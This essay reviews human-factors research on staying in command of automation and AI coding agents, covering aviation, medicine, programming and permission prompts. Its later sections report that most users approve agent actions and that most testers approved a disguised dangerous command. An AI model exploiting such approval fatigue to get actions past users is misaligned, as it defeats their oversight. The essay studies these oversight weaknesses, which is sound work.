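In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg during a non-precision approach, one in which no radio signal guides the aircraft's descent. A slide presentation by Endsley lists the crash as a possible mode error. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, that angle is a little over 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended. If this explanation is right, the pilots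 chose the descent and the automation carried it out exactly, which is the division of labour most people would want, but the pilots were wrong about what they had chosen.

The machine can also change mode without an instruction. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship lost its GPS signal, and the navigation system switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. Currents and wind push a ship sideways, so the estimate gets worse over time. For over 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on course while it drifted many miles away. Boats in the area, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water all suggested that the chart was wrong. The crew didn't act on any of these signs, and discovered the GPS failure only when the ship ran aground.

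The captain could have ordered a change of course at any time during those 24 hours, but nothing on the chart gave him a reason to. The chart combined several sources into one clear picture of the ship's position and did not show how good the underlying data were. Lee and Seppelt also point out that electronic charts remove some informal checking. Mariners who plot positions on paper look over each other's work and mention their doubts. This checking does not appear in a job description, so a designer who automates the plotting is likely to remove it without noticing.

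Accidents like these show that people can lose control in this way, but not how often they do. Most crews who lose a GPS signal presumably notice, and those incidents don't become case studies. Accidents also have several causes, and a good display might not have saved a crew that ignored lights on the shore.

An old instruction can cause a similar surprise. Suppose the hairdresser tells her agent in March that the salon never opens on Mondays, and the agent builds this into the page as a nightly check. In September she decides to open on Mondays and adds the slots by hand, but the check removes them every night. She thinks the page has a bug, when the code is enforcing her own decision from March. She has every right to reverse that decision, but she can't until she realises it is the cause. This could hardly have happened in her old spreadsheet, where nothing changed unless she changed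 it. Lee and Seppelt describe a similar loss in paper mills. When automation moved operators from the plant floor into control rooms, they could no longer use vibrations, sounds and smells to judge how the process was running.

### Thirty pilots and a bad route

An operator who is paying attention and understands the machine may still find that it has done some of her thinking for her. The best-documented case comes from Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They studied how pilots change the route of an aircraft that is already in the air, usually to avoid bad weather. Their 30 volunteers flew for eight major airlines and had on average 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots to a version:

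- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- The constraints version had the same sketching tool, but the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools and also proposed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

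The pilots had the same final authority in every version. The researchers told those using the automatic version, "You may accept either of these plans or develop your own." That version is only at level 4 on the ten-level scale.

One of the four test flights went from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The researchers chose this flight because the program handled it badly. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms that could well have merged before the aircraft got there. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that route, compared with three of those who could set constraints and four of those who had the automatic proposal.

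Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of the ten sketchers, so those four don't seem to have accepted the proposal without thinking. Several of them went wrong later, when they compared routes. After looking at the computer's eastern route, they made a western one, then rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third. They accepted the eastern route by default, apparently without asking what would happen if the forecast for those storms was wrong. One of the pilots who took it said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label, because a designer can't tell from it what to change.

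The numbers from this flight alone are weak evidence. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the choice of route, and with groups of ten, a difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3). A flight from Portland to Northbrook is better evidence that the proposal affected pilots' choices. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms. In each of the two groups that could get a route from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took it, but only two of the sketchers flew the same route. Six sketchers stayed further from the storms, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

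Layton and colleagues trace this difference to the point on the map where a pilot could either turn towards the destination or stay north for longer. Sketchers had to zoom in on that point to draw their route leg by leg, and the enlarged map showed how close the shorter route came to the storms. Some began to wonder aloud what would happen if the weather moved. The pilots with a ready-made route mostly checked it on the national map, where it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable that day, so no harm resulted. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't predicted the effect on this flight.

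The sketchers did worse on another flight. Four of the ten went south around a storm, into headwinds, while 19 of the 20 other pilots went north. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer, and three of the sketchers had never looked at the map of the winds. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketcher went around the weather to the east and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route required. The sketcher who chose the bad gap between the storms found it on his own. Layton and colleagues conclude that "automate less, to keep the person involved" is too simple a rule. They suggest that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm for the pilot to compare, but add that pilots might fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

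The hairdresser could repeat the pilots' mistake with her database. The agent recommends one, and she asks about another that a friend uses. That one costs $5 a month more, so she goes back to the agent's choice. She has made the decision, but she examined only the alternative and never asked what the recommended database would cost after a busy spring.

### Gathering data for a machine expert

Nine years before the flight-planning study, Woods criticized a design that would leave the user with even less control in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). Engineers were then building expert systems of this kind for jobs such as medical diagnosis. The user starts a session, and the machine asks for the data it needs and offers a solution. The user may be able to ask for an explanation, which is usually a justification of the answer. The user then accepts the solution or overrides it.

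The engineers focused on making the solution correct, and left the user to collect data for the machine and filter out its bad answers. Woods quotes a proposal to make such systems more acceptable to doctors by letting them enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. A doctor using this feature would feel consulted without affecting the diagnosis.

The user is still responsible for the outcome and can, in principle, override the machine. But a person who can only accept or reject an answer cannot improve it. Woods feared that users would either find excuses to reject everything or stop deciding at all, because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over responsibility along with authority, whereas users of a machine expert hand over most of the problem-solving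 but keep the responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish later called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

An engineer whom Woods quotes described the same trouble in the design of integrated circuits. The program does the layout without letting the designer take part, but leaves five wires that it can't connect. The designer has to fix them without knowing why the program put anything where it did, so he must rethink the whole problem.

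Woods analysed a hypothetical system and left readers to judge how many real ones resembled it. A modern coding agent looks up much of the data itself and will usually take a correction in ordinary language, so its user can do more than accept or reject. She is closer to the circuit designer when the agent gets stuck. If it builds the whole booking page and then asks her to fix the connection to her payment provider, she'll be starting from nothing. Woods also asked how much a person needs to know to recognise a wrong solution, a question that applies to any tool that proposes solutions. In 1985, very little research bore on the answer. Woods preferred instead to treat the machine's output as evidence for the person to use in reaching her own decision.

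### Trusting the machine too much

Some people go along with the machine. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes a Volvo Cars experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. It also mentions drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers, and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

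Taken alone, the Volvo figure could reflect two different failures. Some drivers may have stopped watching the road, as Bainbridge would have expected, while others may have watched the object get closer and assumed that the car would brake. A loud alarm could help a driver who had looked away, but it might do little for one who thought the car had also detected the object.

In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender". As The Straits Times quotes them, it describes a person who "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". This goes further than what happened to most of the pilots, who made alternatives and compared them. Someone who has surrendered has no separate opinion with which to disagree, so her final authority is of no use to her. Naming the condition doesn't show how common it is. Adopting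 a tool's judgment is also often sensible. The hairdresser, for example, would gain nothing from forming her own view about file formats.

So whether a person relies on a machine too much depends on how good the machine is. Lee and Seppelt use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust generally rises when automation works and falls when it fails, but it changes slowly, and after a bad period people may go on distrusting a machine that now works well. Trust can also depend on features that seem unrelated to performance, such as the colours and layout of the screen. In one study of a route-planning aid, the difference between operators' trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves strongly predicted whether they used it. This is a worry for the hairdresser's database, because she has little confidence in her own judgment about databases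 and would probably rely on almost any agent that seemed competent.

A figure like Volvo's covers only the times the machine was wrong. It doesn't show how many collisions the same drivers avoided because the car braked before they could. A designer needs both numbers to decide how much automation to use.

### How large is the trade-off?

Several researchers have tried to add up the gains and losses of automation. They start from the "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The more a machine does, the better the job goes while the machine works, and the worse it goes when the machine fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2014 test of this idea by Onnasch and three colleagues. Their meta-analysis combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different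 degrees of automation.

The researchers could not average the results directly, because one experiment might measure the time taken to find a fault and another the accuracy of a decision. Instead, they ranked the versions of the machine within each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means that the results improved with every increase in automation, −1 means that they got worse with every increase, and 0 means no relation. Across the experiments that measured each outcome, the average score was about 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the machine broke down, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

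These averages support the lumberjack effect, though the pattern was more consistent for the gains than for the losses. The losses seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, two of the four classes of function that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. An agent that only compares databases is still analysing information, which seems safer, but one that recommends a database is selecting an action. The automatic version of the flight-planning program also selected actions, although the pilots could reject its proposals.

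The scores don't measure how large the losses are. The rankings depended on whether differences were statistically significant, so an experiment in which operators took two seconds longer to recover could get the same score as one in which they took two minutes longer. A designer would need to know the actual losses and the chance of a failure, and no rank correlation can provide either. An agent might save the hairdresser an hour on each of 99 jobs and fail on the hundredth. If the failure wastes ten hours of her time, she still comes out 89 hours ahead, but if it loses her customers' bookings, she may wish she'd never used the agent.

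The measure of failure was also narrow, covering only complete breakdowns, after which operators had to do the task by hand. The flight-planning program never broke down but gave bad advice, which is probably the more common problem with coding agents. The −0.34 doesn't measure the harm from bad advice.

Researchers had hoped that a medium degree of automation would avoid the trade-off by providing most of the benefit while keeping the operator in the loop. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe this hope in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) and call the earlier results mixed. Endsley and Kiris had found support for it in their navigation task. But when Endsley and Kaber tested a range of levels with 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), no level was clearly best on every measure.

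### Do the results hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), doubt that any of this helps people who design complex systems. They had spent about 20 years on realistic simulator studies of process control, in which models from human factors did little to predict how operators performed. (They subtitled a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment".) Their main objection to the meta-analysis is that only four of its 18 experiments included anyone other than students. They pulled out the scores for those four:

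| Participants and setting | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military personnel outside their specialism, commercial simulator | −0.82 | no score | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, laboratory simulator | 0 | no score | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, full-scope simulator | 1 | no score | no score |

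These results don't look much like the lumberjack effect. Even the supposed benefit of automation in routine work appears in only one row, and in another row performance got worse as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may be useful for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they object to applying it to power stations and cockpits.

The table is weaker evidence against the losses. Only one of the four experiments has a score for performance after a breakdown, so the claim that automation makes failures worse has been tested only once here, with a result of zero. The pilots' row is also less reassuring than it looks, because the meta-analysis cites the pilots' experiment as an example of the trade-off, in which automation improved routine performance but performance was worse when it failed, yet doesn't include that experiment in the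 score for breakdowns.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised system that provided one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation dealt with it no worse than the others, and their situation awareness was better. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

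Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but in this study a valve in the plant failed while the automation kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to a fault, but that wouldn't show how they would cope if the system itself gave them a wrong step. This seems to me their most serious objection, because it means the experiment didn't create the situation in which the model predicts harm.

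Wickens and colleagues also object to the study's measurements and sample size. The test of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings mattered most, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' ratings of their own experience did follow the lumberjack pattern, as they reported feeling more out of the loop when automation increased. Wickens and colleagues are defending a model that several of them helped develop, but they call it an open question whether the model holds in real control rooms.

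Jamieson and Skraaning's broader complaint is that designers don't find levels of automation useful, and better experiments wouldn't answer it. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found the concept helpful, and nobody said yes. Several airlines defined levels of automation in their pilot policies and then dropped the rigid definitions, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. A designer could accept this complaint and still worry about operators who can't take over when a machine fails.

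The laboratory experiments may be more relevant to the hairdresser. A licensed nuclear operator has had long training on the plant and works in a crew. The hairdresser is alone with a database she has never heard of, so she is closer to a student who learned a simulated task that morning. But the students knew they were being tested and would soon have to respond to something, while nobody will tell her when to start looking for the overlapping appointments.

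## What must the user still know, and does the tool erode it?

A hairdresser's clients direct her work without being able to cut hair. A client can ask for two inches off and a fringe that stays out of her eyes, and she can see in the mirror whether one side is longer than the other. If it is, she can ask the hairdresser to fix it, or she can go to another salon.

To direct a tool, the user has to know how to state her aim precisely, recognise a bad result and, when the tool fails, take over or find someone who can. People often have some of this knowledge without the rest. The accountant in Anthropic's study could direct and check a Python script, but presumably couldn't have repaired it alone. A programmer who has never worked in a salon could repair its booking page, but wouldn't know that appointments need to overlap.

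So a person can direct well without being able to do the work, at least when the result is easy to judge. If the hairdresser uses a dye that will make the client's hair break a month later, the client can't see this in the mirror, so she has to know something about dye or trust the hairdresser. The hairdresser is in the same position with her database.

Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) say in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* that carrying responsibility requires the knowledge and skill to interpret a situation and act on it, and the authority to do so. A tool could leave a user's authority intact while her knowledge fades from lack of use, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators.

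### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly survived, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) turned off. When the pilots had to fly this way on the arrival, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments.

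Navigating without the computer went much worse. All 16 pilots had trained with the older radio beacons, but none still practised with them. Only one flew the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were two miles or more from the correct place to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also introduced instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. When the altimeter was faulty, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots came close to a stall, and eight set off the stall warning at least four times.

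The weaker skills are the ones a supervisor needs most. An autopilot can hold a heading, but somebody has to notice when the heading is wrong and work out why. Casner told Inside Science that pilots flying without the computers must keep a picture of the flight in their heads: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

The study can't show directly that the pilots had forgotten anything, because nobody gave them the same test before they began using automation. Some may never have been good at these tasks. But the results match a 1971 experiment in which pilots who hadn't flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and track their position. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest that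 pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep the skill better, but distractible pilots may make more errors however they use the computer.

### Doctors before and after AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the large bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They compared the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the software with unaided ones in the three months after. In the later period, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

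The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 such examinations afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they looked. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but a before-and-after comparison can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

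The fall is harder to interpret because doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had it (though this difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment). Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered both figures. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation: doctors who have come to rely on the software do worse without it, so trials that compare examinations with and without it exaggerate how much it helps.

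Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

A Norwegian study has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers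 found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI use.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps people look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once the help is gone. In that case "deskilling" would be the wrong word, since the doctors would still know how to find adenomas.

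The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. The uncertainty for the experienced doctors is wide enough to allow a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which isn't much smaller than the Polish fall. The study also wasn't randomised, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but it relied on past records from only six doctors.

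### A randomised experiment with programmers

If researchers randomly assign who gets the tool, busy clinics and curious users should be spread fairly evenly between the groups, so a large enough difference in results probably comes from the tool. Field data rarely allow this inference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a real difference in practice style between cohorts of users. The difference is consistent with practising with AI help, but the paper's tests do not show that AI caused it.

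*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. They worked on two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution, and half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15% of the total (the paper reports 17%). A difference this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the other group didn't.

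The quiz covered debugging, code reading and the concepts behind the library, all of which Shen and Tamkin consider important for overseeing AI-written code. It did not test code writing. The gap between the groups was largest in debugging, possibly because participants without the assistant had more practice at it. They encountered a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

Scores within the AI group varied enormously with how people used the assistant:

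| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
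| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Randomisation doesn't protect these comparisons, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. The groups are also tiny.

The experiment measured a failure to learn, not the loss of an existing skill. It lasted about an hour, and participants were told to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, so they had little reason to study a library they might never use again. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with agents that do the whole job. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

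### Who makes the choices at the machine

People worried about machines taking over skilled workers' knowledge long before AI agents. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways of automating machine tools, which cut metal parts. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then replayed them to make the rest. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and sent them to the machine on punched tape. American industry mostly chose numerical control. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that it did so partly because managers wanted control of the shop floor.

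A machinist who knows how to make the part can influence how fast the work goes, and can bargain over pay because he is hard to replace. When the office supplies the tape that controls the machine, managers can set the pace more easily and hire someone cheaper to watch it. Noble therefore thought that dividing up the technical choices also divided up power.

Performance could also explain some of this history. The US Air Force paid for much of the early work on numerical control and wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves. A recording can reproduce only what a machinist can cut by hand. This is a good reason to choose numerical control for those parts, but a weaker one for the simpler parts many shops made.

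Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, and Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, wanted machines that left the technical choices to skilled workers. In their human-centred technology, the machinist would program the machine himself on the shop floor, and the computer would help with the calculations. Martin and colleagues use a similar phrase, "computer-aided craftsman", which they credit to an engineer named Jones.

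Part of the argument was about performance, since metal varies and cutting tools wear out. Martin and colleagues cite research from 1988 finding that a feeling for machines and materials still mattered when a computer controlled the machine. But Rosenbrock and Cooley also thought that good work was worth having for its own sake. Rosenbrock observed that an engineer who owned a machine with a person's abilities would think it absurd to have it repeat one trivial movement all day, yet engineers designed such jobs for people. Cooley took the title of his book, *Architect or Bee?* (1980), from Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he imagines the building before he constructs it. Cooley objected to technology that separated the people who imagined the work from those who carried it out.

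Engineers disagreed about these aims. Martin and colleagues describe Sheridan's 1984 survey of 20 experts. The specialists in human–machine systems tended to see variation between people as a nuisance and control as the social objective, while those who studied the social effects of automation saw the variation as an asset and emancipation as the objective.

Cooley's objection also applies to the advice to keep the planning and delegate the execution. If people learn what a good result looks like by making things, a person who stops making them may eventually plan worse. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives this a little support, since the people who had to fix their own errors understood the library better.

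The hairdresser's position differs from that of Noble's machinists. She owns the salon and has never wanted to write code, so the agent takes no satisfying work away from her. It probably gives her some power, because she no longer depends on a web developer who can charge what he likes. The developer may be closer to the machinists' position, since the agent does work he would have done.

### Skills that nobody misses

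Few photographers can develop film, and hardly anyone's photographs are worse for it. Pilots may likewise lose the skill of navigating by radio beacon with little harm. None of the pilots Casner studied practised it, and they need it on very few flights. A pilot or a doctor could use the time that such a skill takes to learn something more useful.

Tools can also let people do work they never learned to do. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without one. The paper suggests that such tools could help people move into software careers. The hairdresser has no database skills to lose, and without the agent she'd have no booking page.

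Most of the research that Shen and Tamkin review finds that less experienced workers gain the most from AI. They mention one exception, in which researchers gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Results improved for the owners who were already doing well and got worse for the others. Perhaps the weaker owners couldn't tell which advice was bad. If so, they still needed judgement that the tool didn't provide.

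A lost skill matters most when somebody needs it to recover after the tool fails. In a cockpit, the pilots have to recover by themselves, possibly within minutes. A doctor whose software stops working can carry on without it, but if she then misses an adenoma, it may be years before anyone finds out. The hairdresser can wait for her page to be fixed, so she can safely do without the skill as long as somebody else has it.

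She might hire a programmer like those in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. If most programmers learn new tools by having an AI write the code, the ones she can hire may be weak at debugging too. But the experiment covered only an hour's work with one library, which is little evidence for such a broad decline. She could also ask a different agent to repair the page. Most people would probably try this first, and it may well work, but she still has to be able to tell whether it did.

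### Practice, manual days and explanations

Casner and colleagues propose more practice without the computers, in flight or in training, and suggest that cheap computer simulators might be enough for practising navigation and diagnosing faults. They didn't test these remedies, but their results suggest that practice has to match the skill. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay sharp but left the flight director on, so they were practising following its instructions. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues think the training may have repeated a few familiar faults. They also suggest that pilots could monitor the automation more actively, but share Bainbridge's doubt that people can keep this up.

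After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did about 47% of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating days with and without the tool weren't enough to prevent it. The Norwegian results suggest that a longer break might help, but neither study compared doctors who had periods of unaided work with doctors who had none. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to different shares of unaided work.

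More evidence supports asking the tool for explanations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among those who asked it to explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. Other trials, with 1,222 people in total, found that assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. These results agree with Shen and Tamkin's table but have the same weakness, which is that people who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn. To find out whether the explanations themselves help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either explanations or finished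 answers.

The hairdresser would learn more from practising for a failure than from asking her agent to explain the database. Every few months, she could have the agent export her bookings to a spreadsheet, switch the page off and run a quiet Tuesday from the file. If the phone numbers are missing, she'll find out while she can still switch the page back on.

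## Can approving the tool's actions keep a person in command?

Designers of AI agents often try to prevent failures by making the agent ask permission before it acts. This is management by consent, level 5 on the ten-level scale. It seems to leave the user fully in command, since the agent does nothing until she approves.

Under management by exception (level 6), the agent acts unless the user objects. Suppose an agent has drafted an email telling all of a salon owner's customers about a new cancellation fee, and she is busy with a client's highlights for two hours. The email goes out, even if the agent has typed $200 instead of $20. Under management by consent, the email would wait for her approval, but waiting can also do harm. If the salon had flooded and the email told customers not to come, she'd want the agent to send it without waiting for her.

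Consent and exception also require different kinds of attention. With consent, she judges one proposal at a moment the agent chooses. With exception, she has to watch the work and notice for herself that something is wrong, which Bainbridge thought people couldn't do for long. She also has to decide when to object, because stepping in early may stop work that would have turned out fine, and waiting until she's sure may leave it too late. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied management by exception with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. In the system they examined, aircraft would choose more of their own paths and the controller would manage only the exceptions.

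Consent looks safer for anything that can wait, but it protects the hairdresser's customers only if she understands what she is agreeing to. If she taps "yes" without reading the email, they see the wrong fee under either arrangement.

### Pilots who agreed to a bad descent

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether trained people understand what they approve. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, air traffic control's instructions and permissions. The automation proposed how to carry out each clearance, and the pilot could refuse.

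Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the clearance combined incompatible goals. For example, a controller might tell a pilot to lose height fast and slow down sharply, which is hard to do in a jet. In others, the clearance was sound but the automation was going to carry it out wrongly.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault was in how the automation would carry out the clearance. They were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected.

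Pilots may miss an extra action because they mainly check that the machine is doing what they asked. That check succeeds even if the machine is also doing something else. To catch the extra action, a pilot has to predict everything the machine should do and compare this with everything it is about to do. Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in forming such predictions.

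The difference between bad goals and bad implementation matters for anyone who does the planning and delegates the execution. Such a user is mostly asked to approve execution, where the pilots' consent was weakest. Olson and Sarter (1999) write in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* that earlier research on consent had not examined this difference, though their own survey data had suggested it was important.

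Real flights contain far fewer conflicts than the simulated ones did. A pilot who had found two or three would probably have become suspicious, so pilots may do worse in ordinary flying, where nearly every proposal is fine. On the other hand, some pilots may have taken less care because a missed conflict in a simulator hurts nobody. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it doesn't show that the pilots would have done better by watching the machine and stepping in.

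### What 97% approval means

Coding agents usually get consent through a permission prompt, which shows the next command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The article also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them. To find out whether users are reading the requests, someone has to slip in one that they should refuse.

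Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test, along with a newer approval rate of 97%. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

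About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may well explain the fall, but it can't explain why more than 80% approved such a command near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed a test environment was safe.

Anthropic had a reason to show that prompts work badly, because it published the result while announcing that new sessions on several of its plans would no longer prompt for each action by default. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. People are probably more careful with their own code, but even someone who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the average tester would miss more than half of them.

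Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Perhaps plans are easier to judge, or perhaps they are wrong more often.

### Do experienced users supervise better or less?

Many people stop approving each action once they know the tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

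Interruptions rose as well. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which is roughly management by exception. On this reading, they supervise at least as well as before and waste less time on harmless commands. A Claude model inferred users' reasons for interrupting from the sessions. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction, which offers some support for this reading because it suggests that at least some users were following the work.

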